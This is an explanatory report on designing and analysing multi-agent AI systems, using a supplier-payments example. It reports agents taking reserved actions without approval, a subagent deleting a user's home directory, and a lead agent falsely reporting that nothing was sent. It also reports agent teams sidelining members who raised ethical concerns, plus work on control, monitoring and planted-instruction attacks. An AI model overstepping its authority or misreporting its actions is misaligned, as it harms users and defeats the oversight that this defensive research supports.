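The evidence that STPA finds more than traditional methods in practice is mixed. Leveson and Thomas state that in every evaluation, STPA found all the scenarios the traditional methods found and many more, at much lower cost. But they teach and promote STPA, and their handbook gives no figures for this claim. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues compared FMEA and STPA on the same forward collision avoidance system and found similar results. In a separate study of STPA alone, *Hazard Analysis Using STPA*, Sulaman et al. identified 14 inadequate control commands or events in the first step and judged the effort moderate.

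*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) reports a more favourable figure from a pilot at Google. Two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in a service, and an analysis done at the outset "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". This judgement was made afterwards, so it shows that STPA can be useful but not that another method would have missed the same defects. The comparison by Sulaman, Beer and colleagues contradicts the claim that STPA always finds more, though it covers only one system. The main reason to use STPA on handoffs is therefore that it directs attention to what each controller needs to know before it acts, which is information that a handoff can lose.

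### Applications to AI systems

In 2025 and 2026, researchers applied STPA to systems ranging from everyday apps to the internal tools of AI companies. Hong, Timperley and Kästner used it on a chat assistant that recommends hiking trails (*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, 2025). With help from GPT-4o, they listed 20 stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, then merged the hazards into 50 under human supervision. The model went through all the losses in a few minutes for less than two dollars. Fifty hazards is far more than Leveson and Thomas recommend, and Hong and colleagues designed controls for only three of them. When they analysed one of these controls, a monitoring dashboard, they found that nothing in their design ensured that an operator regularly looked at it.

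In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) studied a coding agent inside a generic AI company. Their control structure has three controllers: a safety and security team, a software engineer and the agent itself. One unsafe control action is the safety team shutting down the agent too late, after it has produced harmful output. This could happen because the team recognises the danger but has to wait for an internal decision, or because the warning signal is stuck in a queue.

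Carlucci and colleagues also applied a related method to AI companies' published safety frameworks. They found four control actions with no named controller, including incident reporting and the authority to pause or restrict a deployment. The approval rule in the payments system has no named controller either. The researchers worked from public documents, so the companies may have assigned these duties internally. The hazards listed in the study are possible ones for a company to check against its own controls.

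Other work adapts the method itself. *RL-STPA* (2026) reinterprets its steps for controllers whose behaviour comes from training rather than from a control algorithm written by an engineer. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) provides prompts that link the possible causes in a control loop to characteristics of AI. This work does not yet fully cover systems with several AI agents or without a single controller, so anyone analysing the payments system has to extend the prompts to the handoffs.

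### Different analysts, different results

STPA relies on analysts to judge what counts as a loss, where the system ends and who the controllers are. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts would plausibly derive different control structures and hazards from the same documents. They add that this is true of qualitative safety methods in general, and that STPA makes the judgements open to audit without eliminating them. If an analyst leaves the engineer out of the payments diagram, a colleague can see the omission and ask who decides which ledger the tool uses.

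More structure can help too. In a 2025 presentation, Thomas proposed a formal way of building loss scenarios, to guide beginners who get stuck and to let reviewers look for gaps. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, built a tool in which a language model carries out the analysis. The software creates a slot for every combination of controller, control action and type, so that no case, such as "too late", is forgotten. The model must fill each slot with an unsafe control action or a reason why none applies.

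Analysts who fill in the same slots can still differ in how much they find. Tetteh and colleagues had their tool analyse itself and scanned the output for 29 safety principles in two groups. A pair of stronger models recovered 18 of 21 principles in one group and all eight in the other, while a weaker pair recovered 12 of 21 and three of eight. The tool also creates slots only for controllers that the model has already named in free text, so it creates none for a controller the model left out. Some apparent disagreement comes only from differences in naming. An early version of the tool reported total disagreement between models that had given the same controllers different names. Two people who draw the payments diagram independently should therefore agree on names before they compare diagrams.

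### Agents that choose their own steps

A second objection, specific to agents, is that the diagram may be out of date before the work begins, because a lead agent may decide at run time to start three subagents or none, or to send the batch by a new route. Part of the answer is that a control structure describes who can command what and which information can flow, not the steps taken. Leveson and Thomas point out that it does not assume that anyone obeys a command or sends feedback. They also group components at first, drawing two or three pilots as one "flight crew". An analyst can likewise draw all the subagents that prepare batches as one controller, however many the lead agent starts. The payment tool, the credentials and the person who can approve remain the same, so every row of the table still holds.

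This answer fails when the agents can change the structure. If the lead agent gives payment credentials to a new subagent, the system gains a second executing agent that the analysis didn't cover. The designer can either forbid such changes or repeat the analysis for each one. Leveson and Thomas use the term "signposts" for events that trigger a new check of the assumptions. In the payments system, these would include a new tool, a new agent with access to the ledger, a change of ledger connection and a new model. Carlucci and colleagues note that a model upgrade can change an agent's behaviour overnight while the monitoring is still calibrated to the old behaviour.

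### The assumption register

The analysis produces more scenarios than anyone can keep in mind during daily work. The assumption register keeps the safety assumptions, which are the part that matters at a handoff. Leveson and Thomas recommend documenting how and when to check each assumption and what to do if it no longer holds. They advise deciding on the response in advance because people tend to explain away unwelcome warnings. Someone also has to do the checking. Before the 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen, for example, the assumption that two air traffic controllers would be on duty had been false at night for some time.

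At a handoff, the component that relies on an assumption is usually not the one that can keep it true, so the register has a column for each. A cell that nobody can fill in points to a gap in the design. In the original payments system, no component made sure that the approval rule reached the payment agent, and no agent could have noticed the change of ledger unless the payment tool reported which ledger it was connected to. The rows below include repairs for both gaps and can later serve as the basis for alarms and for formal contracts between components.

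The last column has to name an action the receiver can take. The payment agent can hold a batch, for example, but it cannot telephone a supplier. It holds the whole batch rather than just removing the doubtful invoice, because the user approved the batch as it stood.

| Assumption | Who relies on it | Who keeps it true | How a lapse would show | What the receiver does then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
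| Rule: the user has approved this exact batch before any payment | The payment agent | The finance employee decides, and the harness delivers the decision unchanged | There is no approval, or the approved batch differs from the one received | The payment agent saves the batch as a draft and asks the finance employee |
| Verification status: every new account is either confirmed with the supplier or marked "unconfirmed" | The payment agent and the finance employee | The records agent marks new accounts, and only the finance employee removes a mark after calling the supplier | An account differs from the last one paid and has neither a mark nor a confirmation | The payment agent holds the batch and names the supplier to the finance employee |
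| Division of duty: the records agent has compared the invoices with each other and with the past year's payments | The preparation agent | The lead agent sets the period in its brief, and the records agent reports the period it covered | The report gives no period or a shorter one | The preparation agent stops work on the batch and requests the missing comparison |
| Fact about the environment: the payment tool writes to the test ledger during a trial | Any agent that submits a trial batch | The engineer who manages the connection | Just before submission, the tool reports a different ledger | The agent does not submit the batch and alerts the engineer |

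## Arranging the agents and deciding where authority is checked

The first row of the register makes the harness responsible for delivering the finance employee's decision to the payment agent unchanged. Each additional agent between the employee and the payment tool could drop or soften that decision. A designer can reduce this risk by rearranging the agents, or by checking authority at the tool without relying on what the agents tell each other.

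### What speaks for each arrangement

A single agent has no handoffs and reads the user's own words, although compaction can still remove those words from its context. It is also the cheapest option. But the agent that reads invoices from outsiders would also have access to the payment tool, so a misreading or a planted instruction could lead directly to a payment.

A pipeline suits work whose stages always come in the same order. The designer knows every boundary in advance and can put a deterministic check there, meaning a test in ordinary code that always gives the same result for the same input. However, a late stage receives only the record and usually can't get clarification from an earlier stage.

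Agents arranged as peers can pass work to whichever agent is best placed to do it, but they have no central point for enforcing rules. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026), a survey of threats to agents, reports that hierarchical control can support central policy enforcement and the separation of privileges, but also concentrates authority. It also reports that tracking who authorised what is harder when the arrangement changes while the agents work.

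### The same tasks in nine arrangements

*MASDRIFT* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares single agents, peer networks and hierarchies on 600 invented office tasks from eight fields. In each task, the user asks for preparatory work and reserves certain actions for their own approval. One task closely resembles the payments example. The user wants a batch of vendor payments checked and prepared, with nothing paid before approval. The agents have tools for the reserved actions as well as the permitted ones, and nobody attacks or deceives them. The average task has about four required steps, three reserved actions and eleven tools.

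In the hierarchies, supervisors divided the work and passed it to workers. In the peer networks, the first agent received the request and had to involve at least one other. Any of the agents involved could then finish the job. Ordinary code compared every tool call with the list of reserved actions, and a judge model checked the handoffs for lost constraints. The table averages the published results over the five configurations that used one model throughout.

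| Arrangement | Agents | Unauthorized actions | Constraint loss | Tasks completed | Tool calls per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1 | 0.4% | – | 85.1% | 6 |
| Two peers | 2 | 0.8% | 9.6% | 87.0% | 10 |
| Four peers | 4 | 0.8% | 10.7% | 86.3% | 10 |
| Four peers with special roles | 4 | 0.6% | 10.0% | 85.7% | 10 |
| Eight peers | 8 | 0.6% | 9.9% | 85.7% | 10 |
| One-level hierarchy | 3 | 2.7% | 14.7% | 93.9% | 15 |
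| Two-level hierarchy | 7 | 11.7% | 10.4% | 98.1% | 33 |
| Two-level hierarchy with special roles | 7 | 12.6% | 10.5% | 97.9% | 33 |
| Three-level hierarchy | 15 | 19.8% | 12.9% | 98.6% | 69 |

On average, the system took an unauthorized action in 0.7% of tasks when arranged as a peer network and in 11.7% when arranged as a hierarchy. Hierarchies also completed more tasks, 97.1% compared with about 86% for the other arrangements. Most of that gain comes with the first two levels. Adding a third level raises completion by half a percentage point and unauthorized actions by eight points, and it uses about 17 times as many tokens as a single agent. The number of agents doing the work doesn't explain the difference in unauthorized actions, because eight peers took them in 0.6% of tasks, while a three-level hierarchy with eight workers did so in 19.8%.

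Peer networks weren't safer in every respect. With the model DeepSeek V4 Flash, three of the four peer networks let sensitive content reach someone outside its permitted audience in 14% to 18% of tasks, more than any of the hierarchies did.

### Why hierarchies overstep more often

Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to restatement, since a hierarchy puts at least one layer of rewording between the user's request and the agents that have the tools. But the judge found constraint loss in about 10% of tasks in the peer networks too, and at least 93.8% of those losses led to no unauthorized action. The researchers conclude that deeper hierarchies create more opportunities to act on the loss of a rule, but don't lose the rule more often.

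The number of tool calls supports part of this. Agents in a three-level hierarchy made about eleven times as many calls as a single agent. If each call had carried the same risk as in the single-agent runs, the rate would have been about 5%, so the extra calls don't explain the remaining 15 percentage points. Peer networks were no riskier per call than single agents, by the same rough calculation.

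Their data also suggest that agents often overstep even when they still have the rule. Three-level hierarchies of Qwen3.7 Plus took a reserved action in 33.5% of tasks, but the judge found constraint loss in only 1.3%. In at least 32% of tasks, the system therefore overstepped although the judge found no constraint loss. When the researchers tested the judge, it missed about one in six known losses, far too few to explain this gap. The prompts may have contributed, because they told workers to complete their part "end-to-end" but made the single agent responsible for staying within the user's request. The experiment didn't vary this wording.

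When a constraint was lost, it was usually lost at the first handoff, in 88% of cases overall and 72% in three-level hierarchies. About three quarters of these cases come from the two configurations in which GPT-5.6 Sol led the work, so the overall figure describes that model best. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, the share was 53%. Even so, the lead agent's first brief is the handoff record to check first, especially since constraints were lost even though the supervisors' prompt already had a heading for the limits of the user's authorization.

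### A strong lead agent with weaker executing agents

A hierarchy is cheaper to run if an expensive model leads and cheaper models do the rest. Xu and colleagues tested this arrangement by putting GPT-5.6 Sol in charge of agents running GPT-5.4 Nano. The mixed hierarchies took unauthorized actions in 24.9% of tasks, compared with 9.4% for hierarchies that used only Nano and 1.0% for those that used only Sol.

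The Sol-led teams lost the constraint in about half the tasks, whichever model carried out the work, so the researchers attribute the difference to the executing agents. Unlike Nano, Sol tends to hold back even when nobody has passed on the rule. The researchers compare the pattern to a July 2026 incident in which a subagent asked to clean up one project directory deleted most of a user's home directory.

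However, the mixed team also used Nano for the supervisors in the middle. When Sol briefed the Nano workers directly, the rate was 2.7%. It rose to 32.0% with one layer of Nano supervisors in between and 39.5% with two. The weak models may therefore do as much harm when passing on instructions as when carrying them out.

In one recorded run, a user wanted a child's immunisation record prepared for a school and reviewed by a nurse before anyone sent it. Sol correctly included a ban on sending the record in its brief. A Nano supervisor then forwarded an empty message to two workers, who inferred the goal from their subtask and sent the record. In the other branch, the agents received the ban, stopped at a draft and asked the user. Although the two workers had sent the record, the lead agent said in its final report that nothing had gone to the school.

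In another run, Sol was the first agent to drop the rule against sending the note. It wrote a brief of about 1,700 characters for a cardiology note, which included the request to mark the note for the doctor's signature but not the rule. Three Nano workers each sent the note to the referring doctor, released it to the patient and filed it in an outside system.

The 1.0% for Sol is based on few cases. Sol's published rates and token totals fit 200 tasks per arrangement rather than 600, which would make the 1.0% eight runs out of 800. The difference from 24.9% is still far too large to be due to chance.

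### Checking each call against the user's request

If the agents can't be relied on to carry the rule, the system can go back to the person who made it. The first of two defences that Xu and colleagues tested, here called the request check, works in three steps:

1. Before the work starts, a separate model reads the user's request and the names and descriptions of all the tools. It writes one rule per tool, with a scope (what the agents may use the tool on) and an approval stage (now, only after approval, or never).
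2. The system stores these rules outside the agents' messages, so no handoff can change them.
3. Whenever an agent calls a tool, the system compares the call with the rule for that tool and allows it, asks the user or denies it.

The comparison gives two numbers. The scope level is 0 if the call fits the scope, 1 if that is uncertain and 2 if it clearly does not fit. The approval stage is 0 if the request already authorises the action, 1 if the user must approve it first and 2 if the rule forbids it. The stricter number decides:

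verdict = max(scope level, approval stage)

A result of 0 means allow, 1 means ask the user and 2 means deny. Applied to the payments system before the finance employee has approved anything, the rule gives these verdicts:

| Proposed call | Scope level | Approval stage | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a batch from this week's invoices | 0 | 0 | Allow |
| Pay the prepared batch | 0 | 1 | Ask the user |
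| Pay a batch whose number the checker cannot match to the prepared one | 1 | 1 | Ask the user |
| Pay the prepared batch and an invoice from outside it | 2 | 1 | Deny |
| Delete a supplier's record, which the request never mentions | 0 | 2 | Deny |

Even if the payment agent read "ready" as "approved" and is sure that it can pay, the verdict in the second row stays the same, because it depends on the employee's message and not on the agent's reasons. An approval covers only what the user approved, so it wouldn't cover a thirteenth invoice that came in late.

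The check is only partly deterministic. Code applies the formula, but a model writes the rules, and a model judges the scope when code can't settle it. If either model step fails to produce a usable answer, the system asks the user instead of letting the call through.

### Passing a narrower policy down the chain

The second defence, the carried policy, starts from the same rules but sends them along with the work. At each handoff, a model proposes restrictions that suit the subtask. It reads the sender's policy, the subtask and the receiver's role, but not the user's request. Ordinary code then discards any proposal that would loosen a rule and adds the rest to the inherited rules. When two branches join, the stricter rule for each tool applies. Each tool call is checked against the policy that has reached the agent making it.

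This follows the sound principle that nobody can pass on more authority than they have, but it is hard to decide how much authority the next agents will need. Suppose the lead agent hands a supervisor the subtask "check the invoices", with a policy that disables the tool for drafting a batch. If the supervisor's workers later have to draft one, they can't, even though the user asked for it, and no later handoff can restore the permission. Signing the policy would protect it from tampering but wouldn't prevent it from being too narrow.

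### What the two defences cost

The table gives the results for the eight multi-agent arrangements together. The changes in completion are in percentage points compared with no defence.

| Models | Unauthorized actions: no defence | Unauthorized actions: request check | Completion: request check | Completion: carried policy | Required calls blocked: request check | Required calls blocked: carried policy |
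|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 9.5% | 5.1% | +0.7 | −6.5 | 2.9% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 8.6% | 3.1% | −1.9 | −29.3 | 1.4% | 54.5% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 5.2% | 2.0% | +1.1 | −5.0 | 0.7% | 7.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% | 5.2% | −4.1 | −11.4 | 1.6% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.6% | 0.4% | −1.2 | −8.0 | 0.4% | 7.7% |
| Sol leading Nano | 12.5% | 2.0% | −4.5 | −36.3 | 3.5% | 51.7% |

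The carried policy reduced unauthorized actions to zero, or 0.2% with Gemini, but largely by preventing work. In two configurations, it blocked more than half of the calls that the task required. *Deny Without Disabling* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score that detects this problem. It pairs a forbidden use with a required one in the same scenario and counts the pair as a success only if the system blocks the first and completes the second, so a system that refuses everything scores zero.

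The rate of unauthorized actions that remain under the request check overstates the problem, because the experiment had no live user and a program approved every request for confirmation in the main runs. When Xu and colleagues rescored the same runs as if the user had refused every request, the rate fell to 0.1% or less in all six configurations. Refusing everything lowered completion by up to 1.1 points in five of them and by 5.8 points with Sol. These are estimates from finished runs, so the agents could not try another approach after a refusal. With a real user who reads what they approve, the rate would fall between these two results. The system asked for confirmation on only 1% to 3% of tool calls, so the finance employee would not be interrupted constantly.

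The defended agents' prompts also included a note about the policy. This reminder may account for part of the improvement. It would also explain why constraint loss in the Sol-led teams fell from about 45% to 1% even though the check altered none of their handoffs.

For the payments system, the request check is the better choice, but it has two limits that the experiment didn't test. First, every task stated the reserved actions explicitly in the first message, so no user added a rule halfway through. Second, the check covers only what the request contains. The finance employee reserves the payment but doesn't mention new bank details, so the rules a model derives from the request may allow payment to an unconfirmed account once the employee has approved the batch.

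### How a lost fact can cause too much caution or too little

The unconfirmed account is a fact that one agent finds and another must act on. In *Governance at the Boundary*, Li and Wang (2026) studied how such facts pass between agents. Their benchmark, Fiducia-bench, consists of customer checks at a fictional bank, where policy requires the agent to escalate some cases and settle others itself. They ran 100 variants of five scenarios with two models in three arrangements: a single agent, a three-stage pipeline, and a lead agent with subagents. In the two multi-agent arrangements, each agent saw only what the others wrote to it.

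The main measure is how often a fact that had to cross two boundaries did not get from the agent that discovered it to the agent that had to act on it.

| Model | Single agent | Pipeline | Lead agent and subagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0 of 16 lost | 9 of 16 lost | 22 of 26 lost |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 0 of 27 lost | 1 of 30 lost | 1 of 18 lost |

The zeros for the single agent follow from the design, since it has no handoffs in which to lose anything. With the 32-billion-parameter model, the lead agent and its subagents found the facts in 27 of 100 runs, compared with 16 for the single agent, but then lost them in 22 of those 27.

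In two of the scenarios, losing information led to opposite errors. In the first, a company has a hidden owner whom the bank must check and refer. Subagents of the 32B model found this owner in 10 of 25 runs, but the information was lost in eight of those. The customer then looked ordinary to the deciding agent, which escalated too little. In the second, the customer has the same name as a politician on a watch list, but the date of birth and nationality show that they are different people. The agents found this evidence in 16 runs, but it was lost in 14 of them, and the deciding agent escalated a case it should have closed.

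The same can happen with the packaging supplier. The company may pay a fraudster if the note "not yet confirmed" disappears. If "confirmed by telephone on Tuesday" disappears instead, the payment agent holds back a valid batch of payments and the supplier goes unpaid. An instruction to stop whenever in doubt would prevent the fraud but cause the agent to hold back valid payments more often.

The study is small and its models performed badly. Only 8 of 596 runs in the main comparison met all the requirements for success, and many ended because the agents ran out of steps. gpt-4.1-mini lost one fact in each divided arrangement, so we can't tell from its losses which of the two is better. A scripted customer responded to particular words, and code checked the handoffs for set markers, so some of the result may reflect phrasing. Li and Wang also point out that they haven't shown the effect for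 the most capable models or outside bank checks, and that better handoff prompts might reduce it.

### Whether stronger models write better handoffs

In this bank study, the stronger model passed on facts much more reliably. In the office tasks, however, the strongest lead agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, lost the user's constraint most often, 44.7% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the much weaker GPT-5.4 Nano.

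The two results conflict less than they seem to. The other models in the office tasks don't show a pattern of strong models losing the constraint more often. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost it in 1.7% of tasks and Qwen3.7 Plus in 1.1%. Sol's high rate comes from how it writes briefs, as Xu and colleagues partly concede when they call it a trait of the model.

The studies also measured different things. The next agent needs a finding such as a hidden owner to do its job, whereas "Send nothing before I approve" is a limit on something it has no reason to do. A capable lead agent may leave the limit out because it has assigned only the preparation, just as the lead agent in the payments system did not mention approval to the preparation agent. Salle and colleagues found a similar split between requirements and limits in summaries of coding sessions. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it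 by giving the same models both kinds of information to pass on.

The Sol figure is also somewhat uncertain. Most of Sol's constraint losses are cases where the constraint's wording was missing but no violation followed. Two raters relabelled a sample of runs without seeing a person's original labels, and most of their disagreements with those labels on constraint loss were over cases of this kind. A later review upheld the original labels.

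A team choosing a lead agent should therefore test directly whether the agent's briefs convey rules as well as facts. A high score on the task, or restraint when the model works alone, isn't enough to show that they do.

### Norms that nobody puts in the brief

Some limits appear in no request because people take them for granted. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave 12 business tasks to single agents and to teams of agents running the same model. In ten tasks, an AI consultancy advises a client on a problem that real companies had tried to solve in ways that US regulators alleged were unlawful. In the other two, a software team builds a news recommender or a system for treating sepsis patients, and the best commercial result harms the readers or patients.

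With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams achieved better business results than single agents but followed the model's published guidelines less closely. Human raters scored 74 of the proposals for ethics without knowing their origin, giving the teams an average of 0.38 and the single agents 0.72. Part of the gap came from single agents refusing more often, but about 78% of it remained after refusals were excluded.

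The transcripts suggest two causes. First, agents with a narrow job, such as financial projections, contributed without considering the ethics of the whole task, while those with a broader role raised concerns. Second, the other agents ignored those concerns and stopped emailing the agents who had raised them. Adding reviewers did not eliminate the problem. In one software run, an agent whose own design was more balanced approved another agent's plan to maximise misinformation.

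The organisation's structure made little difference across 90 sampled teams, in contrast to the large effect of hierarchy on reserved actions. The choice of model mattered more. With Opus 4.5, the gap in ethics scores nearly disappeared for the consultancy and the sepsis task but stayed the same for the news recommender. Shen and colleagues found no similar gap with the GPT models they tested. Better models may therefore solve part of the problem, though not reliably across tasks.

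A check against the user's request would not have helped in these cases, because the request contained no rule to enforce. If the company never wants to pay small suppliers late to improve its cash position, someone has to write that policy down.

### Giving each agent only the authority it needs

The request check stops a bad call at the last moment but leaves every agent's permissions unchanged. Least privilege, a long-standing principle of computer security, gives each component only the access its job requires, for only as long as it needs it. In the payments system, the payment agent's credentials would work only after the approval and only for one batch, rather than all week, as they do now.

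Developers mostly have to build their own mechanisms for confining agents. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) examined four widely used agent frameworks and found that three have no built-in mechanism and the fourth has only a partial one.

Several proposals use capabilities, which are permissions held as tokens that an agent can't forge. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which each token records its holder, its purpose, the data and operations it covers, where the data may go and how many times the holder may delegate further. Code outside the model checks every action against the token. An agent can only issue another agent a token narrower than its own, and revoking a token also revokes every token derived from it. If the finance employee withdraws the approval, a payment agent that resumes an hour later will no longer have a valid token.

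They tested this in 45 scenarios where an attacker had planted instructions. Two open models tried to do what the attacker wanted in 42 and 44 scenarios, and the system blocked every attempt. The system cannot help when the first token is too broad. They also prove that a check which ignores content and quantity cannot prevent leaks through a channel that the agent is allowed to use and outsiders can see. By the same logic, a token for paying a listed supplier doesn't stop a payment of the wrong amount unless the token also specifies the amount.

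Narrowing tokens sounds like the carried policy, which blocked so much required work. What differs is who decides how far to narrow. *CAPMAS* (2026), another token design, makes the underlying point that a token that can only shrink prevents agents from gaining privileges but can't determine which privileges a request warrants. In the experiment with the carried policy, a model guessed this anew at each handoff. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, leaves it to fixed role definitions. At each handoff, code takes the overlap between what the sender may do and what the receiver's role allows:

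receiver's scope = sender's scope ∩ scope of the receiver's role

A preparation agent would then always keep the tool for drafting batches, as long as the sender also has it. Nobody has compared this approach with the carried policy on the same tasks. In standard tests with planted attacks, the full system lowered the share of completed user tasks by 8.6 percentage points with simulated human approval and 13.9 points without it. In the banking tasks, the drops were 10 and 18.8 points.

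Muruaga's system also forbids certain combinations of actions in one session. This reduced data theft to zero in the tests, even when the experimenter forced the model to attempt it. It did little against single harmful actions within an agent's scope, and 60.4% of such attacks in one set still succeeded. In the payments system, a similar rule could stop any session that has changed a supplier's bank details from paying that supplier.

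Checking at the point of action, with everything the agents have assembled, can also catch forbidden combinations that message-by-message checks miss. In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, several agents each contributed a fragment of a protected record, and one put the fragments together and tried to send the result. Checking each fragment separately let through 413 of 480 forbidden actions, while checking the combined fragments let through none. With either check, the agents completed 459 of 480 permitted actions. Likewise, five batches may each stay below the company's payment limit while their total exceeds it.

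*Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)* (Sun, 2026) proposes adjusting an agent's authority to the current risk while it works, on a scale from 0 (it may only recommend) to 1 (it acts alone). The paper has proofs and a plan for experiments, but no experimental results yet.

### Where the payments system checks authority

The original design relied on the payment agent to determine whether it could pay. In the revised design, the harness keeps the finance employee's message and derives each tool's rules from it. A person reviews the template for payment tasks once. No agent starts with a working payment credential. When the employee approves a batch, the harness issues a credential that covers only that batch's payees, accounts and total, and expires the same day. The payment tool checks each submission against the credential. If there is no approval, the tool saves a draft and asks the employee.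 If the batch has changed, the tool refuses the submission.

The lead agent can still delegate as it likes, because none of its messages can create a credential. Keeping the records, preparation and payment agents separate also remains useful, since the agent that reads outsiders' invoices cannot pay them. A layer of supervisors would add handoffs and tool calls to a job that the three specialists can already do.

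This protects the approval rule even if no agent retains it. The company can also require the tool to refuse any account marked "unconfirmed". But the tool can do this only if the records agent's mark is still attached when the batch arrives, and the batch format has no field for it.

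## Writing a handoff record that can be checked

The batch format needs a field for the "unconfirmed" mark, but the developer of the payment agent also has to know what the preparation agent does and does not guarantee when it fills in a field. Engineers record such guarantees in contracts between components.

### What each component promises and assumes

An assume-guarantee contract lists the assumptions, A, that must hold around a component and the guarantees, G, that the component provides when those assumptions hold. *Specifying and Analyzing Networked and Layered Control Systems Operating on Multiple Clocks* (2024) likens these contracts to component datasheets, which typically guarantee performance only within a stated range of conditions. In software, the idea is known as design by contract, after work by Bertrand Meyer. Song adapts it to AI agents in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*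 (2026).

A component M keeps its contract if each of its possible behaviours either lies in G or occurs when A does not hold:

M ⊆ G ∪ (not A)

If the assumption fails, the contract therefore demands nothing of the component. For two components to fit, what the sender guarantees must imply what the receiver assumes:

G(sender) ⇒ A(receiver)

The mark "ready" in the original payments system does not meet this condition:

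- **The preparation agent guarantees:** a batch marked "ready" is complete.
- **The payment agent assumes:** a batch marked "ready" is complete and approved.

The payment agent's contract requires it to pay only approved batches, provided that "ready" means approved. Because "ready" doesn't mean that, the agent can pay an unapproved batch without violating its contract. A format check doesn't detect the mismatch, because both sides use the same word in the same field.

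A designer can repair a mismatch by strengthening the guarantee or by changing the assumption. The preparation agent can't guarantee approval, because the approval never passes through it. The designer therefore renames the mark "complete" and has the payment agent rely on the harness for the approval:

- **The preparation agent guarantees:** every invoice in a batch marked "complete" has a payee, an account, an amount and an account status.
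- **The harness guarantees:** a payment credential exists only for a batch that the finance employee has approved.
- **The payment agent assumes:** both of these guarantees hold.
- **The payment agent guarantees:** it submits a batch only with a credential for that batch, and only if no account is marked "unconfirmed".

Contracts also help when someone replaces a component. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) gives the standard rule, called refinement, that the new contract may assume no more than the old one and must guarantee at least as much. A new records agent that searches only six months of past payments, instead of the old one's twelve, guarantees less. A new agent that needs a tax number on every invoice, when the old one didn't, assumes more. Either change can break the preparation agent's work,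 even if the new agent does better on average.

Combining the contracts of all the parts gives a contract for the whole system. Any assumption that no part guarantees remains an assumption about the outside world, and it belongs in the register too. In the payments system, these include the assumptions that the finance employee reads a batch before approving it and that the telephone number used to confirm an account belongs to the supplier.

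Code can check some contracts while the agents work. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes how to translate contracts into small programs that follow an agent's tool calls without using a model. In one example, the assumption is that a policy service supplies valid authorization information, and the guarantee is that the agent issues refunds only within the authorized limit. The checker blocks the call if either one fails permanently, but it reports the two failures separately so the developer can tell whether to repair the agent or the source of its information.

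A language model cannot guarantee its behaviour in the strict sense of these definitions, so the most important guarantees should come from code, as the credential does here. There is also no general way yet to use agents' individual contracts to prove that the whole system is safe. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, found no study with a verification method that works for arbitrary arrangements of agents. For now, contracts are mainly useful for exposing mismatches, such as the one over "ready", before the system is built.

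### A complete record for the supplier batch

The preparation agent sends this record to the payment agent before the finance employee has approved anything:

```
format:               payment handoff, version 3
batch:                B-27, 12 invoices, complete, fingerprint 9f3c
task now:             save the batch as a draft, ask for approval
rule
  user's words:       "Pay nothing until I approve it."
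  forbidden now:      any payment from batch B-27
  until:              approval of exactly this batch
  who can approve:    the finance employee
  meanwhile:          keep the draft
accounts
  packaging supplier: UNCONFIRMED, new on this invoice,
                      possible fraud, nobody has called
  all others:         same account as at the last payment
duplicate check
  result:             none found
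  compared with:      this week's invoices, payments of the
                      past 12 months
  search:             completed, by the records agent
ledger expected:      live
may be told to
  amounts, due dates: finance staff, the supplier concerned
  possible fraud:     finance staff only
open:                 call the packaging supplier
                      (owner: the finance employee)
```

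Each field prevents a particular misunderstanding:

| Field | Who fills it in | Why the record needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Format | The harness | The receiving harness can reject a record with a missing or misspelled field |
| Batch | Code | The fingerprint, a short code calculated from the contents, changes if anyone adds a thirteenth invoice |
| Task now | The preparation agent | The payment agent gets a next step that it is allowed to take |
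| Rule | The harness, from the user's message and a template that a person has reviewed | The employee's own words stay next to the four fields of a blocker that Sun and colleagues describe |
| Accounts | The records agent, but only the finance employee can remove "unconfirmed" | Every account must have a status, so that a missing note cannot pass for a confirmation |
| Duplicate check | The records agent, with the search status from code | The preparation agent and the employee can see what the search covered |
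| Ledger expected | The lead agent | The payment tool can compare the plan with the ledger it is connected to |
| May be told to | The harness, from company policy | The payment agent also writes to suppliers and must not warn a fraudster |
| Open | The records agent | The unfinished job has one named owner |

The record has no field for the approval itself, because an agent could fill one in by mistake or copy its value from an old batch. The payment tool needs only the credential.

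The duplicate check records the result and the search on separate lines because an interrupted search also finds no duplicates. Song calls for this distinction wherever an agent relies on evidence. Each required item gets one of four statuses: the agent found a value, the search worked but found nothing, the search failed, or the information is out of date. The agent must never record a failed search as "none". A successful search that finds nothing rules out duplicates only if the source covers everything relevant, and the contract must specify whether it does. If required evidence is missing, the agent must name the missing item and either hold back or pass the decision to a responsible person. Song's contract template also separates known facts from hypotheses and names an owner for each decision. Song has illustrated the proposed method with two cases but has not tested it in a controlled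 experiment.

Vendor guidance can be less demanding. *AGENTOPS01-BP02 Design multi-agent handoff procedures with human-in-the-loop escalation*, from Amazon Web Services, describes a handoff as "a data contract before it is a workflow step". It recommends a versioned format that includes a task description, the completed work, material from memory and the reason for the handoff. A record with only these four parts could be well formed and still omit both the approval rule and the unconfirmed account.

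With the full record, ordinary code can check whether all the fields are present, the fingerprint matches the invoices, the quoted rule appears word for word in the employee's message, and every account has a permitted status. It can't check whether the records agent searched carefully. A valid record also doesn't show that the payment agent has understood it, so the payment agent needs to send a confirmation.

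### Facts survive and restrictions disappear

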